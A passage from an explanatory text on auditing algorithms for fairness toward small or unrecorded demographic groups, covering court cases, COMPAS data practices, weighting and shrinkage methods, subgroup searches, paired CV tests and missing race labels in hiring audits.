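Courts have had to decide whether such a combined group counts. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reviewed a lawsuit by five Black women over General Motors' "last hired, first fired" layoffs at a St. Louis plant. Before 1970, the company had employed one Black woman there, as a janitor. By late 1973 it employed 155 among about 8,500 workers, or 1.8%, in an area where Black women were nearly 22% of the population. The layoffs of January 1974 reached everyone hired after May 1968, including every Black woman except the janitor.

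In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled that the women could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", because this would create a "super-remedy" that lawmakers had not intended. It rejected the sex discrimination claims partly because the company had hired women before the relevant law took effect. The appeals court did not fully accept this reasoning, but upheld part of the result on other grounds after two new Supreme Court decisions.

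*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) illustrates the case with a company that hires only 50 Black men and 50 white women. The real case differed from this example because the district court thought the race claims were viable on their own. But the court did treat the employer's hiring of women, only one of whom, the janitor, was Black, as evidence of how it treated women in general.

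Hsu and colleagues say the judge was concerned about the proliferation of protected classes. Kearns and colleagues accept that nobody can demand equal results for every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. They therefore consider only groups that a simple rule on protected attributes can define. Even then, no known method can check all the groups quickly in the worst case. They used a fast approximate search to audit groups built from 18 protected attributes in a dataset on community crime rates.

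### Race in the COMPAS data

Researchers who study fairness often merge or drop groups themselves. Before they worked on FairGround, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed 142 papers published up to June 2021. Sixty-nine of them used COMPAS, which records race in six categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. In ten of the 69, the researchers could not work out what had happened to the race column. The other 59 divided as follows:

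| Treatment of race | Papers |
|---|---|
| Kept all the groups | 1 |
| Discarded people from some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |

Fifty-three of the 59 papers ended up with two groups, most often by keeping only Black and white people. None of the reduced versions kept Asian or Native American people as separate groups. Comparing "African-American" with "Other" also changes the question, because it puts white defendants in the same category as Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants.

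How researchers form groups can affect which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues found nine papers that used a Portuguese bank's telemarketing records, with seven different combinations of dataset version, protected attribute and dividing line, including three ways of splitting people into two age groups. They trained 13 models on each combination and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness. The performance rankings agreed fairly well across combinations, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. The fairness rankings hardly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.04. In one comparison, the second-best model for fairness under one combination was the second-worst under another.

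The dividing lines between groups do not explain all of this. Some versions compared people by job or marital status instead of age, and a model that is fair by age may not be fair by marital status. The fairness measure was also noisier because it used only people with a positive outcome. Rankings were more stable when Simson and colleagues used demographic parity, which includes everyone.

Some groups are merged before the researcher sees the data. Simson and colleagues point out that the US government has classified people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white. An auditor using records with this classification cannot separate them from other people recorded as white, however many of them the data includes.

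### Later practice

Simson and colleagues checked whether their findings still held for papers from two conferences in 2023. Eight of the ten most popular datasets were the same, and researchers still concentrated on sex, gender and race. They did not count how many of these papers merged or dropped groups.

Some recent papers still merge or drop small groups, though these examples don't show how common the practice is. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) and *Where to Intervene* (2026) both remove everyone in COMPAS who is neither Black nor white. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) divides the same data into "African-American" and "Other". Even *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025), which is about intersectional fairness, merges Asian and Native American people into "Others" because they make up less than 1% of the data. It does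 keep Hispanic people as a separate group, unlike the other three papers.

*A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025), a clinical study, reports excluding Native American patients because there were too few of them, and patients labelled "Other" because the label is too vague. Among the four remaining groups, it estimates that doctors admitted Asian patients to hospital only when their risk of death reached about 0.8%, compared with 0.3% to 0.4% for the others. Merging Asian patients with a larger group would have largely hidden this difference.

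### Weighting by size

Kearns and colleagues keep every group in the analysis but make small ones count for less. For selection rates, their measure is

score of group g = (g's share of the population) × |g's selection rate − overall selection rate|.

Each group's score is its gap multiplied by its share of people, and the system passes if no score exceeds a limit that the auditor sets. A 40-point gap for 1% of people scores 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004, while a 2-point gap for half of people scores 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. With a limit of 0.005, the auditor would flag only the second gap. For false positive rates, the weight is smaller than the group's share, because it counts only the people in the group who truly have the negative outcome.

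Weighting by size reduces noise. In a random sample of 10,000, the standard error of a 20% selection rate is 7.3 points for a group of 30 and 0.7 points for a group of 3,000. Multiplying each error by the group's share of the sample gives about 0.02 and 0.2 points, so the smallest groups' weighted scores vary least between samples. One reasonably large sample is therefore enough to estimate every group's score accurately. Hsu and colleagues call the weighting "a concession" to the difficulty of estimating gaps in small groups.

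A better argument for weighting is that it ranks disparities by how many people they affect. In a population of 10,000, the 40-point gap means 40 fewer people are selected, and the 2-point gap means 100 fewer. But the weighted score is a poor measure of how badly a system treats any particular group. Suppose the hiring screen selects 30% of applicants overall and the limit is 0.01. The screen could then reject every member of any group that makes up less than 3.3% of applicants and still pass. Rejecting all 100 Black women over 50, who are 1% of applicants, would score only 0.003.

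Himmelreich and colleagues also found that collecting more data on a small group can raise the score. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The score is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007. If the developer collects more records until the group makes up 20% of the data, the score becomes 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14, assuming for simplicity that both accuracy figures stay the same. The model treats the group no worse than before, but its unfairness score is 20 times higher.

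They tested this by training models on growing portions of small subgroups, each no more than 10% of its dataset, and reported results for four datasets in detail. In the census and bank data, the score rose for every small subgroup as its records increased. In the medical spending and Titanic passenger data, it rose at least at first for nearly all of them. When they enlarged the whole dataset while keeping each group's share the same, the scores held steady or tended to fall. The measure therefore discourages collecting more data specifically from small groups, which auditors of those groups need.

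An auditor can avoid this effect by fixing the weight at the group's share of the target population, whatever its share of the sample. This is consistent with the method of Kearns and colleagues, who define the weight as a population share and assume a random sample. With a fixed weight, the score would change only if the estimated gap changed, but the small group would still count for very little.

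### What a sound measure should do

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for measuring fairness across small groups. The first, minimal justice, is that the standard should not be lower for some groups than for others, especially groups with a history of discrimination. Size-weighted measures violate this requirement because they allow a group ten times smaller to have a gap ten times larger. Disadvantaged groups tend to be underrepresented in data, so the weighting can lower the standard for the people it should protect.

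The second requirement, consistent conceptualization, is that a measure should apply its idea of fairness without exceptions. If fairness means equality, a measure that allows severe discrimination as long as it is likely to affect few people does not measure fairness.

The third, incentive compatibility, means that a measure should not reward people for avoiding data or for making predictions they know are wrong. Demographic parity can reward knowingly wrong predictions when base rates differ, because it rules out even a perfect predictor, as Hardt and colleagues objected. Himmelreich and colleagues also object to any measure that shows greater fairness only because someone dropped data based on group identity, and the impact ratio is open to this objection.

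Their own measures, the optimist's and the pessimist's, hold every group to the same minimum standard regardless of size, but don't require equal results across groups. If the required accuracy is 80%, a model that is 95% accurate for white people and 81% accurate for Black people passes. Someone who thinks the 14-point gap is itself unfair would need another measure.

### Testing the reasons for leaving groups out

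Few papers justify their handling of race, so Simson and colleagues partly infer the reasons. They mention convenience, privacy, concern about unstable results and the use of methods designed for two groups.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish some figures. If a report shows that the screen rejected all three deaf applicants, anyone who knows one of them learns that person's result. But an auditor can still calculate and investigate the rate, then omit it from the public report and state there that the group was left out. Dropping people from experiments on COMPAS doesn't protect their privacy, because the full records are already public.

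Unstable estimates are a more serious concern. The COMPAS data that Himmelreich and colleagues used include only six Native American men aged 25 to 45, too few for any method to show much about how a model treats such men in general. Acting on such small numbers can also do harm. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes "fairness overfitting", in which a developer makes a model less accurate to correct gaps that are only noise.

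One proposed measure keeps every group but counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If the confidence interval for the gap contains zero, the group scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. For the 100 Black women over 50, whose interval runs from 2.2 to 18.0 points, the score is 2.2 points.

This does not lower the standard according to a group's share of the population, but it has other problems. A group too small to judge gets the same zero as a group the system treats fairly. The score can also rise with more data. If there were 1,000 Black women over 50 with the same selection rate, the interval would start at about 7.5 points, and that would be the score.

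Uncertainty is a reason to withhold a verdict on a group, but it does not justify giving the group someone else's rate. The merged "Other" category has a more precise rate than either of its parts, but it describes neither of them. (Statistical pooling is different, because it borrows information from other groups while still estimating a separate rate for each.)

A group with a small share of the data can still include many people. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* also uses US census survey data, drawing a sample of 50,000 from about 843,000 records across three states. A group with a 1% share would have about 500 people in the sample and more than 8,000 in the full data. The study still divides race into White and Non-White.

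Some techniques for training fairer models need exactly two groups, but that is a weak reason to limit an audit to two, because an auditor can calculate selection rates for six groups as easily as for two. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) say in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that most of the literature still assumes two groups. They provide formulas and open-source software for auditing more than two, including groups defined by combinations of attributes.

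In research on training, the method doesn't always explain why small groups are dropped either. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) reduces COMPAS to its two largest racial groups but applies its method to five racial groups in larger census data. Since the method can handle more than two groups, the size of the smaller COMPAS groups is a more likely reason. When a method is limited to two groups, Simson and colleagues want researchers to say so explicitly and reviewers to insist on it.

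## What can an auditor do about groups too small to measure?

An auditor who keeps a small group separate, instead of merging or dropping it, still has to assess how the system treats its members. Several methods can help, but each relies on an assumption that may not hold.

| Remedy | What goes in | What comes out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more records | New members of the group, or records from other years and sites | A more precise rate for the group | The added records resemble the ones in question |
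| Borrow from other groups | Every group's results | A steadier estimate for each group | The group does not differ much from the others |
| Search with error control | Results for many groups | A list of flagged groups, few of them false | Each group has enough records for the statistics to work |
| Build test cases | Pairs of cases that differ only in a sign of group membership | The effect of that sign on the decision | The constructed cases resemble real ones |
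| Apply a decision rule | The gap, its uncertainty and the costs of error | An action | Someone has set the costs and thresholds sensibly |

### Collecting more records

In the hiring example, the auditor needs about 126 Black women over 50 to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point gap in selection rates. If the employer records its applicants' race, sex and age, the auditor can sample those women directly. Otherwise, the auditor has to collect these sensitive details from about 12,600 applicants to find 126 women in the group, because only 1% of applicants belong to it.

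True positive rates are harder to measure, because someone has to establish who truly qualifies. To detect that the small group's rate is 60% when the rate elsewhere is known to be 70%, the auditor needs about 188 qualified members of the group, or 470 applicants if 40% qualify. If each applicant has to take an hour-long work test, people whom the screen may be treating badly spend 470 hours on the audit. The auditor can pay them and collect only the details that the comparison requires. Even so, a file with the race, age and job history of a few hundred people can identify individuals without their names. Those who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse.

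Combining records from several sites gives an auditor more data on a small group, but it can create a gap in selection rates that exists at none of the sites. For example, an employer might use the same hiring screen at two offices. The city office selects half of all applicants and the rural office selects a tenth, with no difference between groups at either. The small group has 10 applicants at the city office and 90 at the rural one, so the screen selects 5 + 9 = 14 of the 100. Each office also has 5,000 other applicants, and the screen selects 3,000 of those 10,000. The combined rates are 14% for the small group and 30% for everyone else. An auditor can avoid this by calculating the gap within each office and averaging the gaps, which gives zero here. The average is useful only if the gap is similar at both offices.

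Records from earlier years have a similar problem, because the employer may have changed the screen since then. If the old applications survive, the auditor can run them through the current version so that every decision comes from the same system. But the employer may have promised applicants that it would delete their files.

### Borrowing from other groups

When collecting more is impossible, an auditor can use the other groups' results to steady the estimate for a small one. This technique is called shrinkage, because it moves each group's rate towards the average, and it moves small groups furthest. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, applied a Bayesian version to census and COMPAS data. In its simplest form,

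estimate for a group = w × (the group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the average rate), with w = n / (n + λ).

Here n is the number of people in the group, and λ controls how strongly the estimate is pulled toward the average. *MESD* (2026), which measures whether a model's explanations are equally stable across groups, uses this weight. The auditor can choose λ or calculate it from the data. In the usual Bayesian derivation, λ is σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance between individuals and τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups.

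Suppose the hiring screen selects 30% of applicants on average, and the true rates of different groups have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then σ² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, τ² is 0.0025 and λ is 84. A group therefore needs 84 members before the estimate gives its own selection rate as much weight as the overall average. The table shows the estimate for a group in which the screen selected 10% of the members.

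| People in the group | Selected | Weight on the group's own rate | Estimate | Ratio to the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0.26 | 24.7% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.54 | 19.1% | 0.64 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.78 | 14.4% | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0.97 | 10.5% | 0.35 |

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average. If the assumed spread is right, the raw rates of groups of 30 typically miss the true rates by 8.4 points, and the shrunken estimates miss by 4.3. But if the screen selects only 10% of one group, the shrunken estimate for 30 of its members will be almost 15 points too high on average, whereas the raw rate would typically be within about 5.5. In the table, the shrunken estimate passes the four-fifths threshold, although an ordinary significance test on the same 30 people would have flagged the group. The method treats extreme results as probably luck, so it does worst for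 groups whose true rates are extreme, including those an auditor is trying to find.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed spread. If the true rates vary by 10 points instead of 5, λ falls to 21 and the estimate for the group of 30 is 18.2%, well below the threshold. An auditor usually estimates the spread from the other groups in the dataset, and there may be only a few of them.

Regression is a more refined way to borrow from other groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) estimates each group's rate from terms for its race, sex and age, a separate term for the exact combination, and averages of other relevant facts, such as patients' earlier hospital visits. The method penalizes large terms. With no penalty, it returns the raw rates, and with a very large one, it gives every group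 the same rate. It chooses a penalty in between by testing how well the estimates predict held-out records.

The regression must include a separate term for each combination. In the earlier example, a screen selected 30% of each race and each sex but only 10% of Black women. A regression with terms for race and sex alone would estimate 30% for Black women. Adding a term for the combination lets the regression recover the 10%, but the penalty may still shrink that term, most readily when the group is small.

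To measure the benefit, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions of diabetes patients as an entire population, so they knew every group's true rates. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000, as an auditor might. One sample contained 2,689 women but only six Hispanic women over 80. They compared raw rates with their regression, two classical shrinkage formulas and the method from *Model-based metrics* (2021), which models the scores a system gives people and borrows information from similar groups.

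Their regression and the two classical formulas came substantially closer to the truth than the raw rates on six metrics, with the greatest improvement in groups of 25 or fewer. Herlihy and colleagues chart the errors but don't state a percentage reduction. Their confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. An auditor would need 56% more records to narrow a standard interval by 20%, so at best a group of 30 becomes as informative as a group of 47. That is useful, but the gain is too small to help much with a group of six. The intervals from the older method were narrower still, but they missed the true value too often.

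In a second test, Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed five commercial speech recognition systems, whose errors were highest for Black men and lowest for white women. The regression moved both groups' error rates towards the average. The data consisted of 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers, and the rates moved further when the researchers counted each speaker once. They found strong evidence that race and sex combined to produce more than the sum of their separate effects when they counted recordings, but none when they counted speakers. An auditor who treats many records from a few people as independent will overstate what the data can show.

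Shrinkage therefore suits an auditor who wants the best overall picture of many groups. An auditor deciding whether a particular group has grounds for complaint should report the raw rate and its interval alongside the shrunken estimate, and state the assumed spread of true rates across groups.

### Searching many subgroups

Often nobody knows in advance which group to worry about. An auditor can test them all, as long as the procedure allows for false alarms. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès do this in five steps:

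1. The auditor lists the groups and sets a tolerance, such as a false positive rate 5 points above the average.
2. For each group, the auditor calculates the gap between its rate and the overall rate.
3. A computer resamples the records several hundred times and recalculates the gap each time, which shows how much it varies by chance.
4. From this the auditor calculates a p-value for each group, roughly the chance of seeing a gap this large if the true gap were only 5 points.
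5. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure decides which p-values are small enough for a flag.

In the last step, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with a threshold that rises along the list. With ten groups and a 10% limit, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.011, 0.028 and 0.045, and the rest are above 0.1, the third is the last to fall below its threshold, so the auditor flags the groups with the three smallest p-values. With a Bonferroni correction at the same level, the threshold would be 0.01 for every group and the auditor would flag only one.

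The guarantee means that if the auditor repeated the exercise many times, on average no more than 10% of the flagged groups would have true gaps within the tolerance. The auditor can't tell which flags are false, and a group without a flag may still have a gap larger than the tolerance. The groups also overlap, since a Black woman under 25 also counts as a woman and as a Black person. Himmelreich and colleagues assume that each person belongs to only one group. Cherian and Candès prove that the guarantee still holds for overlapping groups when the metric records a yes or no for each person, as a false positive rate does.

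However, the proof covers only large samples in which no group's share of the data is close to zero. Resampling fails when everyone in a tiny group has the same result, so the procedure could flag a group with high confidence based on just three people, all of whom COMPAS wrongly rated high risk.

Cherian and Candès applied the method to 6,781 people in the COMPAS data, divided into about 50 groups by race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, exceeded the average by at least 5 percentage points. The method flagged nearly every group under 25, and among Black defendants it flagged younger people in particular. A search for groups with lower precision, where a high-risk rating was more often wrong than average, flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25. ProPublica's comparison of Black and white defendants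 could not have shown the problem with age.

Researchers have since tried to make such searches more sensitive without adding false positives. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) keeps the Benjamini–Hochberg step but calculates the p-values differently. *FairTree* (2026) tests which characteristics are associated with higher errors, and reports that another search tool, SliceLine, found real differences only at settings that produced far too many false positives.

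With about 38 people per group, an auditor either misses most of the problems or accepts many false flags. Tang and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulated audits of 26 groups that shared 1,000 records. Half of the groups had disparities at twice the tolerance. A cautious test found 19% of those groups, and on average 4% of its flags were false. A more sensitive test found 58%, but 16% of its flags were false. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, so none broke the rule, the sensitive test still flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for the cautious test.

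Tang and colleagues also searched the COMPAS data again, this time for groups with low precision. Using a cautious test, they estimated that precision for white women under 25 was at least 15.4 points below the overall average. They left out six groups of women with fewer than eight people each, including Hispanic women in all three age bands. So controlling errors helps when an audit tests many small groups at once, but it doesn't help with the smallest groups.

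### Building the test cases

An auditor who can submit cases to the system doesn't have to wait for members of a small group to apply. The auditor can take a set of CVs, send each one twice with only the name changed, and count how often the decision changes. The number of CVs is then a design choice. In an invented audit of 400 CVs, the results might be:

| | Selected with a Black woman's name | Rejected with a Black woman's name |
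|---|---|---|
| Selected with a white man's name | 100 | 28 |
| Rejected with a white man's name | 12 | 260 |

The selection rates are 32% and 28%. The evidence that names matter comes from the 40 CVs for which the name changed the decision. If names made no difference, these would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 28 to 12 would occur less than 2% of the time.

Pairing reduces the sample an auditor needs because each CV serves as its own comparison, so differences between applicants cancel out. The paired audit needs about 480 CVs, each sent twice, whereas detecting the same 4-point gap among real applicants would need about 2,060 people from each group. Pairing also avoids the problem of unknown outcomes, because the two versions of each CV have identical qualifications.

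These advantages come from removing much of what makes real applicants differ. Suppose the screen ignores names but rejects anyone with a career break of more than two years, and 30% of women have had such a break against 5% of men. The screen puts women at a disadvantage, but swapping names would not reveal this. The auditor would have to vary the career break as well, and would only do so if they already suspected it mattered. Swapping names can also produce unrealistic CVs. One that lists membership of a men's football team under a woman's name may get a response that real women never face.

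The choice of names also limits the conclusion. Four hundred CVs with the same two names show only how the screen treats those two names. The 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers have the same problem. A name can also suggest age or social class as well as race, so an auditor should use many names for each group.

A language model that screens CVs may give different answers to the same CV or favour whichever candidate appears first. The auditor therefore has to send each version of a CV several times, vary the order of candidates, and check whether changing the name shifts the decision more than resending the same CV does.

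A paired audit can therefore show that a sign of group membership changes decisions, which is strong evidence of unequal treatment. But it does not measure what share of the group's real applicants the system rejects, and it cannot rule out that the system disadvantages the group through other characteristics.

### Turning weak evidence into a decision

Whatever the method, an auditor often finds a gap that might be real. One response is to count only the part of the gap that chance cannot explain, which *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls the significant excess. For the 100 Black women over 50, it was 2.2 points.

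The paper mainly uses the score to train models. Its method, SAFER, penalizes a model for a group's disparity mainly when the evidence for that disparity is strong. In the German Credit data, the training set of 500 people contained 32 groups with about 16 members each, and almost no disparity was statistically detectable. SAFER left the model's prediction error almost unchanged, at a log loss of about 0.53. Without the evidence requirement, the same penalty removed gaps that were mostly noise and raised the loss to about 0.69, no better than giving everyone a 50% chance.

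SAFER gives a score of zero to any group whose interval contains zero, so it can do little about a real disparity in a small group, as the paper acknowledges. Finer categories make this worse. If the auditor splits the 100 women into two groups of 50, each with the same 20% selection rate, both intervals contain zero and the score drops from 2.2 to zero. The paper's overall measure averages the score across groups, so if one of 80 groups scores 2.2 and the rest score zero, the result is 0.03 points. An auditor who uses the score should publish it for each group, with the intervals.

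Another response is to choose an action that fits the strength of the evidence. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, use four inputs: the observed gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant records from the group. They combine these with the costs of acting and waiting to recommend one of four outcomes:

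| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Mitigate | The evidence of a meaningful gap is strong and precise, and the group has enough records |
| Collect data | The gap may be important, but there are too few records or too much uncertainty |
| Monitor | There is a possible concern that does not yet justify a fix or a special data collection |
| No action | The evidence does not currently support intervening |

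Whether to act depends on both the probability of a disparity and how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose the screen selects six of 30 people in a group, or 20%, against 30% on average, and the auditor wants to know whether the true gap exceeds 5 points. If groups' true rates typically vary by 5 points, the probability that it does is about 29%. If they vary by 10 points, it is about 55%. An auditor who thinks a missed disparity is three times as bad as a needless fix should act whenever the probability is above 25%, which it is under either assumption. An auditor who thinks the two errors are equally bad should act above 50%, so the decision depends on which assumption is right, and the auditor cannot test that with 30 records.

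Fan and Wang compared their rule with simpler ones in simulations. They scored each rule by its average penalty over the simulated cases, with a heavier penalty for missed bias (failing to act on a gap that warrants action) than for a false alarm (acting on a gap that does not).

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the observed gap alone | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
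| Use the confidence interval alone | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Always mitigate | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
| Fan and Wang's rule | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

Their rule cut the average cost by 19.2% compared with acting on the gap alone. Both kinds of error fell by a much larger percentage, so the cost must include something else, presumably data collection and monitoring. The researchers set the costs, and different ones would give a different reduction.

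The rule did worst when real disparities were very rare, which is when poor performance would matter most to a small, mistreated group. A version that the researchers had calibrated in other conditions waited too long for evidence, so its loss was 54.5% higher than that of the best possible rule for that setting. Its loss was still lower than that of acting on the gap alone.

Fan and Wang also applied the rule to 38 audits of standard datasets. Acting on the gap alone would have meant mitigation in 32 of them. The rule recommended mitigation in eight, more data in 20, monitoring in six and no action in four. Nobody knows the right answers for these audits, so the comparison shows only how the advice changes. Collecting more data, the most common recommendation, is little help when the group is tiny or the system will be retired before the data arrive. For rare but severe harms, Fan and Wang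 suggest pooling outside data, deliberately sampling the group or taking precautions without waiting for the usual evidence.

### Treating a group as unresolved

For some groups, none of this will produce a usable estimate. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) concludes that with limited data nobody can guarantee a model's fairness for every subgroup. The paper's training method covers subgroups above a minimum size and groups defined by a single attribute, such as all women. The smallest subgroups are protected only through these broader groups, and a broad group's average can hide how a system treats the small subgroups within it.

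An auditor should report which groups are too small to measure. KAISEN, the tool that Roy and colleagues built for medical models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and reports how likely the audit was to detect a given difference. For the group of 30, an auditor could report six selections, an interval of about 8% to 39% for the selection rate, and the verdict "unresolved".

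When a group is too small to measure, the auditor should still read the system's decision rules and ask whom each one affects. In the General Motors case, anyone who knew the "last hired, first fired" rule and when the company had hired Black women could work out who would lose their jobs, without a significance test. The auditor can also examine what a system predicts and which features it uses. A reader could suspect a flaw in the health care algorithm from its design alone, because it predicted costs instead of illness. For a hiring screen, an auditor might ask whether it scores recorded speech, which could harm deaf applicants, or whether it penalizes career breaks.

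Complaints and interviews can reveal problems that the dataset doesn't record. A deaf applicant might explain that the online assessment had no captions. This one account can't establish a rejection rate, but an auditor can check whether the captions exist. If they don't, the problem affects every deaf applicant who relies on them. Complaints are a poor guide to how common a problem is, and a lack of them is weak evidence of fair treatment, because many people never learn that software rejected them and others lack the time or confidence to object.

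These sources also help auditors design better tests. If interviews suggest that career breaks matter, the auditor can build pairs of CVs with and without a break and measure the effect directly, even when the group's own records are too few to show it.

Small numbers also make it practical to examine every case. If the screen rejected 24 of the 30 applicants, a reviewer can read all 24 files in a day or two and compare them with the files of similar applicants whom the screen selected. The reviewer's judgement can be biased, so it helps to hide names and have a second person read the same files. The review can find qualified people whom the screen wrongly rejected, and the employer can then interview them, but it can't establish how the screen would treat a larger number of applicants from the group.

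## What if the dataset does not record people's groups?

A New York audit of hiring software calculated results by race for 10 million job applications. That calculation excluded almost 40 million others from the same period because the applicants' race was unknown. *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired*, an article by McCormack and Schwarz for the New York Civil Liberties Union, describes the case without naming the software.

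The figures appear to concern Eightfold AI, whose software scores how well a candidate fits a job. BABL AI, an outside auditor, reported on that software in *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), where the race table adds up to 10.58 million applications. In that version, dated May, the auditor notes that applications without a recorded race or gender were excluded but does not say how many. Eightfold AI's *OFCCP AI Vendor Information* (2023) dates the company's latest audit to 16 June, so a revised version of the report may give that number.

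Later audits of the same software, reported in BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) and Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026), do give a count. The impact ratios compare racial groups by the share that scored above the median.

| Year of audit | Race known | Race unknown | Share known | Lowest impact ratio by race | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (May version) | 10.6 million | Not given | Not given | 0.88 | Pass |
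| 2025 | 16.2 million | 60.3 million | 21% | 0.96 | Pass |
| 2026 | 15.5 million | 85.6 million | 15% | 0.94 | Pass |

Even the smallest racial group in these audits had more than 27,000 applications, so sampling error is small. But the ratios describe only applications with a declared race, which were a shrinking share of the total. Eightfold described its 2023 dataset as a representative sample, but it meant a sample of applications with declared race or gender.

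In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found that 83% of the 116 New York audits they collected reported missing race or sex data for some applicants. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

### Why labels are missing

Some organisations never ask people which groups they belong to. US health insurers lack race data on most of their members, partly because collecting it is expensive, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019). Other organisations ask but don't share the answers. Eightfold gets its data from applicants or from the employers that use its software, so a blank may mean that the applicant declined to answer or that the employer didn't share the answer.

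The law can also limit the collection of group data. US lenders may not require applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans to state their race, though mortgage lenders may collect it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that lenders can invite applicants to volunteer the information for use only in checking compliance.

Many people refuse to state their group when asked. Kallus, Mao and Zhou mention fear of discrimination as a reason, and McCormack and Schwarz point to research suggesting that people hesitate when they don't know how an organisation will use their answers. Someone who expects discrimination has more reason to leave the question blank, so refusal may well be more common in the groups an audit is meant to protect. Labels can also be missing because of when the question is asked. An employer that asks about race only at the interview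 will have labels for the people its initial screen selected and almost none for the people it rejected.

### When answering depends on the decision

Missing labels distort an audit most when a person's chance of reporting their group depends on both the group and the system's decision. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants to the hiring screen are Black and 8,000 are white, and that the employer asks about race in a survey sent with each decision. White applicants reply 60% of the time, whatever the decision. Black applicants reply 60% of the time if selected but only 35% of the time if rejected.

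| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 2,600 of 8,000 (32.5%) | 0.62 |
| People who replied | 240 of 800 (30%) | 1,560 of 4,800 (32.5%) | 0.92 |

The screen fails the four-fifths test by a wide margin, but in the survey data it passes comfortably, with a ratio of 0.92. A survey of ten million applicants with the same reply rates would give the same ratio, with a very narrow confidence interval.

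Other patterns of nonresponse cause less error, or none. If Black applicants replied less often but their replies did not depend on the decision, each group's selection rate would still be right. If rejected applicants of every race replied 35% of the time, both rates would be too high, but the ratio would be 0.66, close to the truth. Nonresponse can also exaggerate a disparity. If only rejected white applicants replied at the 35% rate, the survey would show a ratio of 0.44.

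An auditor can look for this problem without knowing anyone's race by comparing the selection rates of people who replied and people who did not. Here the screen selected 32% of those who replied and 27% of those who did not, which shows that replying was related to the decision. Gerchick and colleagues want audits to report the selection rate for people who did not disclose their group, which the New York law does not require. Equal rates would not prove that the data are sound, because distortions in two groups can cancel out.

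### How far the missing people could move the result

Gerchick and colleagues also calculated how wrong the published ratios could be. Suppose a group has N known applicants, of whom the software selected S, and x applicants have no recorded group. If all x belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie in the range

S / (N + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (S + x) / (N + x).

The lower end of the range assumes that the software rejected everyone whose group is missing, and the upper end assumes that it selected them all. For the Black applicants in the survey, with 4,400 people's groups missing, the range is 5–89%. Knowing that the screen selected 1,200 of the 4,400 narrows the range only to 6–72%. Applying the same formula to Eightfold's 2026 audit gives a range of 2–99% for the share of Black applicants with high scores.

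Across the New York audits that reported how many people had no recorded group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is the worst case, in which the missing people all belong to one group, and they almost certainly do not. If they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure would be 28%. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that assumption too, since the research they reviewed suggests that people who withhold their group differ from those who state it. For the smallest groups, such as Native Hawaiians, a few missing labels meant that the ratio could take any value.

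### Guessing race from a name and an address

Auditors who have no labels often infer them from a proxy. The best-known method for race in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data:

Pr(group | surname, address) = Pr(group) × Pr(surname | group) × Pr(address | group), divided by the sum of the same product over all groups.

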